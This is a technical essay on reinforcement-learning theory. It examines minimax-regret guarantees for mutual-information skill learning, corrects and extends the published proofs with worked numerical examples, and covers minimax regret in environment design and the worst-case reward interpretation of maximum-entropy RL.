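Suppose the learner starts there, at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the reward is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. If it stays at that point, its regret is 0.35 and its KL penalty is 0. If it switches completely to a1, its regret is 0 but its KL penalty is 0.310. The sum of the two is smallest when it takes a1 about 80% of the time and a2 otherwise. The regret is then 0.142 and the KL penalty 0.100, for a total of 0.242.

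Without the KL term, the learner would move to the optimum without penalty, so every initialization would be equally good. Eysenbach and colleagues give two reasons for including it. It can guard against overfitting when the learner has seen only a few samples of a noisy reward. It can also represent how much learning the new task requires, under an idealised model in which the learner takes one natural-gradient step directly in the space of occupancies. In both cases, one nat of KL has the same weight as one unit of reward, which matters when rewards are limited in size.

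### The proof

Eysenbach and colleagues solve the learner's last move first. With $q$ and $r$ fixed, the learner wants to minimise $D(\rho\,\|\,q) - \langle\rho,r\rangle$. Consider the distribution that reweights $q$ by the exponential of the reward:

$$\rho_r(s) = \frac{q(s)\,e^{r(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s'} q(s')\,e^{r(s')}$$

Their proof finds it by the calculus of variations, but we can also check it directly. Writing out the logarithms gives, for any $\rho$,

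$$D(\rho\,\|\,q) - \langle\rho,r\rangle = D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_r) - \ln Z$$

The divergence on the right is zero at $\rho = \rho_r$ and positive everywhere else, so the minimum is $-\ln Z$. The learner's cost becomes

$$L(q,r) = \max_{\rho^+\in\mathcal{P}}\langle\rho^+,r\rangle - \ln\sum_s q(s)\,e^{r(s)}$$

The second term is the *log-partition function*. It acts as a soft maximum, lying between the average reward under $q$ and the highest reward in any state $q$ visits.

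The adversary now maximises $L$ over $r$. Since $L$ already contains a maximum over $\rho^+$, and two maximisations can trade places, we can let the adversary pick a target occupancy $\rho^+$ first and the reward second. For a fixed target, the expression is concave in $r$, and its derivative with respect to $r(s)$ is $\rho^+(s) - \rho_r(s)$. Setting this to zero gives $\rho_r = \rho^+$, or

$$r(s) = \ln\frac{\rho^+(s)}{q(s)} + b$$

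Up to the constant $b$, the worst reward is therefore positive in states that the target visits more often than the initialization does, and negative in states that it visits less often. The constant adds $b$ to both the best return and the log-partition function, so it cancels, leaving $D(\rho^+\,\|\,q)$.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe the adversary's second choice as a reward for which the target is optimal, but the algebra doesn't impose that condition. For example, the occupancy halfway between $q^*$ and a1 is (0.625, 0.275, 0.1), and the formula gives it the reward (0.329, −0.492, 0). Under that reward, this occupancy returns 0.070 and a1 returns 0.214, so the target is not optimal. The missing condition does no harm, because the adversary also maximises over targets, and at the joint maximum the target must be optimal for its reward.

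The game is now to choose $q$ to minimise the largest $D(\rho^+\,\|\,q)$. By the capacity identity, the best $q$ is the KL centre and the value of the game is the maximum mutual information. The theorem's restriction to achievable initializations makes no difference, because the KL centre is achievable.

### Adapted occupancies that no policy can produce

The first step of the proof has a gap. The rules require an achievable $\rho$, but the formula for $\rho_r$ comes from minimising over all distributions, so $\rho_r$ may not be achievable in the environment. The repair below and the checks on regret and reward scale that follow it are calculations from the definitions and do not appear in the 2021 paper.

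If the learner starts from $q^*$ again and the reward is 3 in C and 0 elsewhere, the formula has the learner adapting to an occupancy with 0.69 in C, but no policy can put more than 0.3 there. The best return is 0.9 and the log-partition function is 1.068, so $L$ is −0.168. The sum of regret and KL divergence can't be negative, since both are at least zero. The learner does best by switching to a3, which leaves no regret and has a KL divergence of 0.154.

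The theorem still holds because a lower bound and an upper bound on the worst-case value of $J(q,r)$ are equal. For the lower bound, removing a constraint from a minimisation cannot raise the minimum, so $J(q,r) \ge L(q,r)$ for every reward. The rest of the proof is correct when applied to $L$, and it shows that the largest value of $L$ over all rewards is the divergence of the farthest achievable occupancy from $q$. The largest value of $J$ over all rewards is therefore at least this divergence.

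For the other direction, the learner always has the option of adapting fully. Whatever the reward is, it can move to an optimal occupancy $\rho^+$, which is achievable by definition. Its regret is then zero and its cost is $D(\rho^+\,\|\,q)$, which is at most the divergence of the farthest occupancy. Together the bounds give

$$\max_r J(q,r) = \max_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}} D(\rho\,\|\,q)$$

This holds for every achievable $q$, so it gives the exact worst-case cost of any starting point and not only of the best one. For the three-action example:

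| Initialization | Farthest occupancy | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | a2 | 1.456 |
| Always a3 | a1 and a2 | 0.426 |
| Each action a third of the time | a1 and a2 | 0.328 |
| a1 and a2 half the time each | a1 and a2 | 0.310 |

Starting from one specialised policy does poorly, but the equal mixture of all three actions is only 0.018 worse than the optimum. A specialised start can be much worse than in this table. In the two-room example, a learner that starts from the policy of never moving gives room Y zero probability. Any move then has an infinite KL penalty, so the learner stays, and its regret is half of whatever reward the adversary places in Y.

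The repair also changes the picture of the worst-case reward. The formula $r = \ln(\rho^+/q) + b$ describes the rewards that maximise $L$, but many others are equally bad for the learner. Suppose it starts from $q^*$ and the only reward is in state A:

| Reward in A | Regret | KL cost | Total cost $J$ | Closed form $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.100 | 0.242 | 0.227 |
| ln 8, about 2.08 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.240 |
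| 10 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.310 | −1.202 |

From ln 8 upwards, the learner adapts all the way to a1 and incurs the full radius. A larger reward can't increase this amount, because a1 is already optimal. So here the adversary needs only a large enough reward on a single state, not a finely tuned one. The closed form, by contrast, turns negative, because it lets the learner choose distributions that put nearly all their mass on A.

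Yang and colleagues object to the starting point itself. They point out that most practical methods adapt from one of the learned skills, not from the average of all of them. They define a *worst-case adaptation cost* instead, in which the learner sees the reward and then starts from the nearest skill:

$$\text{WAC} = \max_r\,\min_{z}\, D\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho_r^+\big)$$

Here $\rho_r^+$ is the optimal occupancy for $r$, and $z$ ranges over the learned skills. If the skills are a1 and a2, the worst target is a3, and this cost is 0.426. It uses the divergence from skill to target, whereas the theorem uses the divergence from target to skill. With the theorem's direction, the cost of moving from either skill to a3 is 0.479.

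The average is only 0.154 away from a3, so a learner that starts at the average has a lower worst-case adaptation cost (0.310) than one with a choice of skills (0.479). But when the reward strongly favours a1 or a2, the learner with a choice of skills has no adaptation cost, while the learner at the average has a cost of 0.310. A skill set that also included a3 would have no adaptation cost for any reward, but maximising mutual information gives a3 no weight.

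### The vanishing regret

The abstract of the 2021 paper describes the initialization as "minimizing regret against adversarially-chosen reward functions", but the learner's regret is zero at the worst-case reward. The formula for that reward makes $\rho_r$ equal to $\rho^+$, so the learner's best response is the optimal occupancy. The value of the game is therefore just the KL penalty for moving from the initialization to that occupancy.

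With a1 as the target and $q^*$ as the start, the reward (taking $b = 0$) is

$$r = \Big(\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.45},\ \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.45},\ \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1}\Big) \approx (0.575,\ -1.504,\ 0)$$

Action a1 returns 0.310 under this reward, a3 returns −0.325 and a2 returns −1.146, so a1 is indeed optimal. The learner could also stay at $q^*$ or go halfway:

| Adapted occupancy | Regret | KL cost | Total |
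|---|---|---|---|
| $q^*$ (no adaptation) | 0.728 | 0 | 0.728 |
| Halfway to a1 | 0.364 | 0.070 | 0.434 |
| a1 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.310 |

The learner does best by adapting fully, which leaves it with no regret. Regret still affects the outcome, because the learner adapts to avoid it.

The maximum in the theorem is strictly a supremum when the target never visits some state that the initialization does visit. The formula then gives a reward of minus infinity in that state, which the adversary can approach but not choose. In the two-room example, the KL centre is (0.8, 0.2), and never moving is one of the two policies farthest from it. If the adversary puts a reward of −5 in room Y, the learner cuts its time there from 20% to about 0.2%. Its regret is 0.008 and its KL divergence from the initialization is 0.213, for a total of 0.221. As the reward in room Y falls further, the regret shrinks to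 zero and the total approaches the radius, 0.223.

More accurately, the KL centre minimises the worst-case penalty for adapting, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on how badly the agent performs. A small radius does not ensure a good return when the agent cannot adapt. A learner frozen at $q^*$ has a regret of 0.728 under the reward above and 7.28 under ten times that reward. With no limit on rewards, the adversary can make any fixed policy's regret arbitrarily large, unless all achievable policies have the same occupancy. The bound of 0.310 holds only because the learner can always accept the penalty and adapt.

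### Small rewards and a different centre

The theorem leaves rewards unbounded and gives the KL term a weight of one. Changing the weight alone does not change the best starting point. If the penalty per nat of movement is $\beta$ units of reward instead of one, the adversary can multiply its reward by $\beta$, and every loss in the game is multiplied by the same factor. The value becomes $\beta$ times the KL radius, and the KL centre remains the best starting point.

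This changes if every state's reward must lie between $-R$ and $R$, with the weight again equal to one. A learner that stays at $q$ has a regret of $\langle\rho^+ - q,\,r\rangle$. The adversary maximizes this by choosing a target and setting the reward to $R$ in every state that the target visits more often than $q$ does, and to $-R$ in the others. The regret is then $R$ times the *L1 distance* $\|\rho^+ - q\|_1$, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

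Adaptation helps only slightly when $R$ is small. Moving an L1 distance of $x$ improves the return by at most $Rx$. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL divergence, it costs at least $x^2/2$. The net gain is therefore at most $R^2/2$, and

$$R\,\max_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}}\|\rho - q\|_1 - \tfrac{R^2}{2} \;\le\; \max_{|r(s)|\le R} J(q,r) \;\le\; R\,\max_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}}\|\rho - q\|_1$$

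As $R$ shrinks, the squared term becomes negligible. The best initialization then minimizes the L1 distance to the farthest occupancy, and this initialization need not be the KL centre.

The two-room example shows the difference. The KL centre, (0.8, 0.2), has L1 distances of 0.4 and 0.6 from the two ends of the polytope, and the midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), is 0.5 from both. Solving the learner's problem exactly for both starting points gives these worst-case costs:

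| Bound on rewards $R$ | From the KL centre | From the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.172 |
| ½ ln 5, about 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 0.288 |

The midpoint is the better start for rewards below about 0.80, and the KL centre is better above that. Since only the ratio of $R$ to the KL weight matters, the better start also switches if rewards stay fixed and the KL weight increases.

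In the three-action example, the two centres coincide. The point (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) is 0.7 from both a1 and a2 in L1 distance, and no point can be closer to both, because they are 1.4 apart. Large rewards aren't needed there either. With $b = 0.464$, the worst-case reward for a1 becomes (1.040, −1.040, 0.464), and swapping its first two entries gives the one for a2. For any initialization $q$, the average of $L$ over these two rewards is at least 0.310 by Jensen's inequality, so $L$ is at least 0.310 for one of them. The theorem therefore holds exactly in this environment whenever $R$ is at least ½ ln 8, or about 1.04.

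As rewards become too small to be worth adapting to, the 2021 game approaches an older one that Regan and Boutilier (2012) studied in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. In the older game, the designer knows only that the reward lies in some bounded polytope. The learner picks one policy and does not adapt. The adversary picks a reward from the polytope and a rival policy, and the learner's loss is the difference in return between the two policies. If the polytope contains every reward between $-R$ and $R$, this loss is exactly $R$ times the L1 distance to the farthest occupancy. In the two-room example, the solution to the older game is the midpoint.

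To use the theorem, a designer therefore needs a rough idea of how large the rewards will be relative to the penalty for changing the agent's behaviour. If the rewards are large, the KL centre is the best starting point or close to it. If they are small, the best starting point is close to the policy the designer would choose for an agent that never adapts.

### Minimax regret against maximin return

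The theorem measures performance by regret. A cautious designer might first consider return instead, and choose the policy whose lowest possible return is highest. This is the *maximin* rule. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) attributes maximin to Wald and the alternative, *minimax regret*, to Savage.

Maximin return cannot distinguish between starting points when the adversary can choose any reward between $-R$ and $R$. The adversary assigns a reward of $-R$ to every state, so every policy returns $-R$. Without a bound, the worst return is minus infinity for every starting point. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each policy's return with the best policy's return under the same reward. A constant reward adds the same amount to both returns, which is also why $b$ cancels in the proof.

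The same issue arises in other cautious methods. An appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) considers a planner that is unsure of the reward and penalises trajectories whose value varies a lot. Adding a constant to the reward features would not affect a planner that maximises expected reward, but it changes what the risk-averse planner does. The designer therefore has to choose a reference point, and the appendix considers three: the initial state, the feature counts from training and the expected reward across trajectories. Regret already has a reference point, which is the best achievable return.

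Even when maximin gives an answer, it can be a poor one. Suppose an agent in the three-action example must commit to one policy, and the reward will be either 1 in A or 0.1 in C. No policy can earn more than 0.03 under the second reward, so the maximin agent always takes a3 to guarantee that amount. Compared with always taking a1, it gains 0.02 if the reward is in C and loses 0.45 if the reward is in A. The minimax-regret agent takes a1 about 96% of the time and a3 otherwise, and its regret is at most 0.019 under either reward.

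Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it penalizes a policy under a given reward only if some other policy would have done better under that reward. It also guarantees the designer that if the chosen policy has a maximum regret of $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any reward in the set.

In experiments, Dennis and colleagues let the adversary choose the environment instead of the reward. An adversary trained to minimise an agent's return can simply build mazes in which nobody can reach the goal, and the agent learns nothing from those. To avoid this, they trained a second agent alongside the first and rewarded the adversary for the difference between their scores, which approximates regret. An impossible maze gives a difference of zero, so the adversary earns more by building mazes that are hard but solvable. They also proved that minimax regret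 selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between success and failure is larger than the variation within either.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested both kinds of adversary on an agent that could learn the wrong goal. A mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so a mouse that runs to the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for cheese. They proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected return on any mixture of the mazes, however rarely the cheese was elsewhere in training. In practice, methods that approximate minimax regret did better than training on random mazes, but they did not always prevent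 the mouse from learning the wrong goal.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues switched the adversary to minimising return, the agents did not become capable in any of the mazes. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. They attribute the failure to the agents almost never receiving a reward, which left them nothing to learn from. In an unsolvable maze, as with a reward of $-R$ in every state, no policy does better than any other.

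*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning under minimax regret can stop too early. Once the agent reaches the lowest achievable bound on its regret, the adversary keeps choosing environments where no further reduction is possible, and the agent stops improving in the others. The paper's refinement selects a minimax-regret policy that also acts well in those other environments. The 2021 theorem leaves no such choice of starting point, because the KL centre is unique.

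More strangely, regret depends on the options available, including ones that nobody uses. In the three-action example, the starting points $q^*$ and (0.42, 0.42, 0.16) have worst-case costs of 0.310 and 0.325, so $q^*$ is better. Adding a fourth action that leads to A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 reverses the ranking. Neither starting point needs this action, but its distribution is 0.511 nats from $q^*$ and only 0.310 from the other point, so the worst-case costs become 0.511 and 0.325. This makes sense for an agent that may have to learn any available behaviour, but it means that the best starting point can change whenever the environment gains an action.

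Savage objected that a person who applies minimax to payoffs may choose to ignore even extensive evidence, and he suggested minimax regret instead. Parmigiani later argued that minimax regret has the same flaw (Sadler, 2015, *Minimax and the value of information*).

A simpler form of that worry applies to the initialization, because the worst case doesn't depend on how likely each reward is. Suppose the designer is nearly certain that the agent will have to seek out state C. An agent that starts at a3 would then have nothing to learn, whereas $q^*$ visits C only 10% of the time, the lowest share possible for any policy in this environment. The worst-case criterion still selects $q^*$ as the best start, since a3 is 0.426 nats from a1 and a2.

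## Why the skills miss the optimal policy for many rewards

The simplest way to use a set of skills for a given reward is to try each one and keep whichever earns the most. In the three-action example, this works badly for a reward in C, because the best action is a3 and the skills are only a1 and a2. Eysenbach and colleagues formalise this kind of failure in their Theorem 6.4, which states that, in general, skill learners that maximise $I(s;z)$ do not recover the set of all optimal policies.

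The skills sometimes include an optimal policy for every reward. In the two-room example, the only two vertices are staying and walking, and both are skills, so one of them is optimal for any reward. But each vertex of an occupancy polytope is strictly best for some reward, so if the skills leave out a vertex, there are rewards for which no skill is optimal.

Action a3 gets no skill because it lies inside the KL radius. Eysenbach and colleagues plot a three-state process with the same outcome, in which the learner keeps two skills. Adding another vertex there would reduce the average divergence and therefore the mutual information. Yang and colleagues point out that allowing more skills does not bring back a vertex inside the radius.

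### At most one skill per state

Even vertices far from the average can lose out, because the learner can use only so many at once. Eysenbach and colleagues show this by counting equations. The average occupancy has $|\mathcal{S}|$ entries that sum to one, which leaves $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ free numbers, and the common distance of the skills from it is one more unknown. Each skill in use adds one equation:

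$$D\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,q^*\big) = C$$

With $|\mathcal{S}|$ skills there are as many equations as unknowns, so any further skill could satisfy its equation only by coincidence. The proof rules this out by assuming that the vertices are not *concyclic*, which here means that at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ of them lie at the same KL divergence from any single point. Under that assumption, MISL keeps at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ distinct skills.

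Information theorists know a version of this bound that doesn't need that assumption. A channel with $n$ possible outputs never needs more than $n$ inputs to reach its capacity. *Intrinsic Capacity* (2017) proves a step towards this, that a sender can ignore inputs whose output distributions are mixtures of the others. For skills, this leaves only the vertices. *On the Optimality of Time Division for Broadcast Channels* (2016) includes another ingredient, that a distribution over inputs achieves capacity exactly when it uses only inputs at the full radius and produces the unique optimal output distribution.

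The bound then follows from Carathéodory's theorem. In a space of $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ dimensions, any point that is a weighted average of some set of points is also a weighted average of at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ of them. The centre $q^*$ is a weighted average of vertices at the full radius, so it is also a weighted average of at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ of those vertices. An optimal set of at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ vertices therefore always exists, and the concyclic assumption only rules out larger ones.

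Larger sets occur in symmetric environments. Suppose an agent chooses once among six actions, whose distributions over A, B and C are the six orderings of the numbers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All six lie 0.201 nats from the uniform distribution, which is the centre. Using all six equally achieves the capacity, and so does using only the three rotations (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) equally. The full set contains an optimal policy for every reward, but the rotations do not. With a reward of 1 in A and 0.5 in C, the best action returns 0.75 and the best rotation 0.65. Mutual information is the same for both sets, so a learner that maximizes it has no reason to prefer the full set.

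Yang and colleagues draw a similar case with five vertices on one circle, and observe that a learner may end up with skills that are nearly alike. (Three of the five vertices solve the problem only if they surround the average, although the paper says that any three would.) To choose among tied solutions, they propose a measure called LSEPIN. It is computed by taking, for each skill, the mutual information between the visited state and whether the agent is using that skill, then keeping the lowest value in the set. Their theorems relate a higher LSEPIN to a lower cost of adapting from the nearest skill, but only for sets of at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ skills. Beyond that size, LSEPIN can be misleading. It is 0.100 nats for the three rotations and 0.040 for all six actions, so choosing the higher value would select the set that lacks half of the optimal policies.

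The bound matters because the number of vertices can grow much faster than the number of states. With ten states and four actions, a learner keeps at most 10 distinct skills (ties aside), while the polytope can have up to $4^{10}$ vertices, about a million. Eysenbach and colleagues include a five-state example in which every deterministic policy corresponds to its own vertex. They conclude that for each optimal policy among the skills, exponentially many others can be missing.

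### Why more codes give duplicates

In the abstract model, giving the code more dimensions or making it continuous cannot produce more skills, though some designers of skill learners have tried this. A code affects the visited states only through the occupancy of the policy it selects, so Ji and colleagues merge all codes that share an occupancy without changing the mutual information. Once the learner has its optimal skills, extra codes duplicate those skills and add no mutual information.

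This tendency persists even when the learner has enough codes for all three vertices. In the three-action example with three equally likely codes, assigning one code to each action gives 0.237 nats. Assigning two codes to a1 and one to a2 gives 0.279 nats, even though the duplicate makes the weights uneven. The learner therefore does better on its own objective by leaving a3 out.

The same thing happens when the set of possible behaviours is infinite. In the *binomial channel*, a sender chooses a success probability between 0 and 1, and the receiver sees the number of successes in $n$ trials. No binomial distribution is a mixture of others, so no choice is redundant in the geometric sense. Yet according to *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (2026), the optimal sender uses only finitely many probabilities. Their number is at most of order $n/2$, and the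 paper proves that it is at least of order $\sqrt{n\log\log n}$. Neither a continuous code nor a larger network would change this.

### Adding actions or training on single transitions

Eysenbach and colleagues also checked whether two simple changes to the training would recover the missing vertices. One is to include the agent's actions in the objective by maximising $I((s,a);z)$. Their counting argument then gives an upper bound of $|\mathcal{S}|\cdot|\mathcal{A}|$ distinct skills. The flow equations tighten this to $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)+1$, because they remove $|\mathcal{S}|$ dimensions from the polytope. But the additional skills lie at vertices of the state–action polytope, and several of these vertices can have the same state occupancy.

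The counterexample has three states, four actions and seven policies, given as a table of state–action occupancies. Summing over actions gives seven points in the triangle of state distributions. Six are the corners of a hexagon, and the seventh, roughly (0.453, 0.318, 0.229), lies inside it. Maximising either $I(s;z)$ or $I((s,a);z)$ covers three of the six corners.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Every entry in the table is positive, so all seven policies sometimes take each action in each state, whereas the policies at the vertices of a complete state-action polytope are deterministic. The learner in the example is therefore choosing from a fixed set of seven policies, not from all the policies possible in the environment.

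In a complete environment, counting actions as well as states can help. If the three-action example also counts the start state and the action taken there, a3 must get some weight, because otherwise the pair "start, a3" would have zero probability under the average and a3 would be infinitely far from it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its share is about 8%. But the objective also rewards differences between actions that have no effect. After landing in A, B or C, the agent stays there whatever it does, so skills that reach the same state can still be distinguished by the action they repeat. This contributes $0.9\ln 3$, about 0.99 nats, which is more than three times the most that the choice of destination alone could contribute. The optimum can therefore use nine distinct skills for three state occupancies.

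The other change replaces mutual information with a collection of simple tasks. For each state and action, the agent trains a policy with a reward of 1 for taking that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Eysenbach and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions, deterministic moves, a uniformly random start and $\gamma = 0.5$. In it, none of these policies is optimal for a reward of 1 in both state 1 and state 2.

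The states can be arranged in a row with state 3 in the middle. From either end the agent can stay or move to the middle, and from the middle it must move to one end. An agent trained to repeat any single transition on the left will leave the right end to get there, and vice versa. The new task amounts to avoiding state 3, which none of the training tasks rewards. The missing policy stays at whichever end it starts from and returns 0.833 under the new reward. The best of the trained policies returns 0.75, because it passes through the middle to reach the transition it was trained to repeat.

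In the three-action example, however, a policy trained to reach C would take a3, so training on single-state rewards finds all three vertices, while maximizing mutual information finds two. Each method misses vertices in some environments.

### Missed vertices, missed rewards and lost return

"Many rewards" can refer to the number of vertices without a skill, the proportion of rewards for which no skill is optimal, or the return the agent loses. Theorem 6.4 and the exponential comparison are about the number of vertices. The other two quantities depend on the shape of the polytope, and the calculations below give them for small examples.

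Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policy is best, so a reward on three states can be reduced to a direction in the plane of the triangle, an angle between 0° and 360°. A corner of the polytope with an interior angle of $\theta$ is optimal over a range of $180° - \theta$, so sharper corners are optimal for more directions. The angle at a3 is about 127°, so a3 is optimal over a range of 53°, or 15% of all directions. Actions a1 and a2 are optimal for about 43% each. If the rewards in the three states are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, these percentages are also the probabilities that each action is best.

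Mutual information measures distance by KL divergence, which has no fixed relation to these angles. If a3 led to C 39% of the time instead of 30%, with the rest split evenly between A and B, it would still lie inside the radius and get no weight, even though it would be the best action for about 20% of reward directions.

The loss also varies within the 15%. For a reward of 1 in C, the better skill earns 0.1 of a possible 0.3, a regret of 0.2. If the reward is also 0.4 in A, a3 returns 0.44 and a1 returns 0.42, so the regret of choosing a1 is only 0.02. The reward on C alone has the worst-case regret among reward vectors of the same size, where we measure size after subtracting each vector's average. Regret is a safer measure than the fraction of return earned, which changes with the zero point. If we add 1 to every state's reward in the first example, the skill earns 1.1 of a possible 1.3,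 but the regret is still 0.2.

The three quantities differ further in a final example, where an agent chooses once among twelve actions whose distributions are evenly spaced on a small circle around (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). One action favours A, with (0.433, 0.283, 0.283), and another avoids B, with (0.383, 0.233, 0.383). All twelve are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their KL divergences from it are slightly different. The divergence is 0.0239 nats for the three actions that each avoid one state, 0.0216 nats for the three that each favour one state, and in between for the other six. MISL therefore keeps only the three avoiding actions. For a reward of 1 in A, the best skill has an expected return of 0.383, while the best action has an expected return of 0.433.

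| Environment | Vertices without a skill | Reward directions with no optimal skill | Largest regret, for reward vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action example | 1 of 3 | 15% | 0.245 |
| Six orderings, using the three rotations | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0.169 |
| Twelve actions on a circle | 9 of 12 | 75% | 0.061 |

The environment with the fewest missing vertices has the largest regret. Placing more actions on the same circle would bring the share of missed directions close to 100% without changing the largest regret. So we can't judge how well the skills perform by counting missing vertices. How well they do on average over random rewards is a separate question.

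### Choosing a skill or adapting from the average

The negative result is consistent with the theorem that the same skills provide the best starting point against a worst-case reward, because the two results concern different uses of the skills. In Theorem 6.4, the agent picks a learned skill and runs it unchanged, so it incurs no adaptation penalty but keeps whatever regret remains. In the minimax theorem, the agent starts from the average of the skills and is penalized for adapting, but it can reach occupancies that no skill produces.

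The three-action example shows how the costs differ:

| Reward | Choosing the better skill: regret | Adapting from the average: regret + KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in A | 0 | 0.142 + 0.100 |
| 1 in C | 0.2 | 0.068 + 0.073 |
| 10 in C | 2 | 0 + 0.154 |

Choosing an existing skill is better than adapting when the reward favours a skill the agent already has. Otherwise, the regret from choosing grows in proportion to the reward, while the penalty for adapting to reach a3 never exceeds 0.154.

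Both results follow from the KL radius. A policy strictly inside it is too close to the average to be a skill, but for the same reason takes little adaptation to reach. A vertex excluded because of a tie lies exactly at the radius, so reaching it takes no more adaptation than reaching a skill. The minimax guarantee therefore holds without skills at the missing vertices, but only if the agent can adapt in the way the theorem assumes. Eysenbach and colleagues call that procedure somewhat unrealistic, and Ji and colleagues later analysed choosing a pre-trained skill instead.

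An agent can also combine finished skills without training a new one. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) compare two ways of doing so in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*. A *set-max policy* picks the skill with the highest expected return and follows it, which Theorem 6.4 rules out as a way to reach optimality. *Generalised policy improvement* chooses, in every state, the action that would be best if the agent then returned to one of its skills. Zahavy et al. prove that this never does worse than the set-max policy.

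The combination does much better in the three-action example. For a reward in C, the agent compares first actions and chooses a3, which leads to C 30% of the time, even though neither skill ever takes it. To do this, the agent needs to know the value of each action under each skill, including actions the skill avoids. One step of lookahead may also not be enough when the best policy departs from every skill several times in a row. Alegre and colleagues proved that the combination is optimal for every linear reward if the set of policies covers all of those rewards, but mutual-information skills in general do not cover them all.

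Other methods build the policy set directly for worst-case linear rewards. Zahavy and colleagues, for example, repeatedly find the reward on which the current set has the lowest return and add an optimal policy for that reward. Their method maximizes the lowest return rather than minimizing the highest regret, so it does not guarantee full coverage either. In the three-action example, with reward vectors of length at most 1, a set containing only a3 already has the best possible worst-case return, so an algorithm that starts with that set stops without adding a1 or a2.

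## What maximum-entropy training guarantees when the reward is changed

Unlike skill learning, *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* (MaxEnt RL) starts with a reward, but that reward may be wrong, for example because the designer made a mistake or estimated it from limited data. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) proved that the training objective equals the return under the worst reward in a certain set. The proof is sound, but when the agent has finitely many actions, every reward in that set is at least as high as the original.

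### The objective

For a policy $\pi$ and episodes of $T$ steps, MaxEnt RL maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ is the entropy of the policy's action choices in state $s$. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action there and reaches its maximum, $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$, if all actions are equally likely. The *entropy coefficient* $\alpha$, also called the temperature, sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. It equals 1 below unless stated otherwise. Rewards may now depend on the action as well as the state. The sum has no discount factor because ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step has the same effect.

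When the agent makes a single choice, the optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$, and the maximum of $J$ is $\alpha\ln\sum_a e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. Over several steps, the same formula applies in every state, with the reward replaced by the action's long-run value. The optimal policy therefore takes every action with positive probability and is most random where several actions are about equally good.

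### Entropy as a worst case

In Theorem 5.2 of the 2019 paper, an adversary picks a probability distribution $q(\cdot \mid s)$ over actions for every state and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \ln q(a \mid s)$$

The *robust set* contains every reward the adversary can produce this way. The theorem equates the MaxEnt objective with the worst return over this set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big] = \min_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \ln q(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

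The proof needs only one fact about entropy. In a given state, the adversary's change adds, on average over the agent's actions,

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln q(a \mid s) = \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) + D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

This is the average code length from universal coding, for actions drawn from $\pi$ and encoded with a code built for $q$. The divergence is never negative, so the adversary must add at least the entropy. It adds exactly the entropy when it sets $q = \pi$, which makes the worst reward $r - \ln\pi$. Summing over time steps gives the theorem. Since the equation holds for every policy, the policy that maximises $J$ also has the highest worst-case return over the set.

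Randomness helps because the adversary keeps the reward low by predicting the agent's actions. The bonus $-\ln q$ is small for actions that $q$ makes likely and large for the others. If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary can put all the probability on that action and add nothing to the reward. Against a random agent, it has to spread the probability over several actions, so the agent receives some of the bonus. Grünwald and Dawid had already proved the corresponding result for prediction, where maximising entropy minimises the worst-case logarithmic loss, and Eysenbach and Levine extended it to rewards.

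### The two-armed bandit

Both of Eysenbach and Levine's papers on this subject illustrate the theorem with a *bandit*, a single choice among arms that each give a reward. Arm 1 gives a reward of 2 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1. The MaxEnt policy chooses arm 1 with probability $e^2/(e^2+e)$, or 0.731, and arm 2 with probability 0.269. Its expected reward is 1.731 and its entropy is 0.582, so the objective is 2.313.

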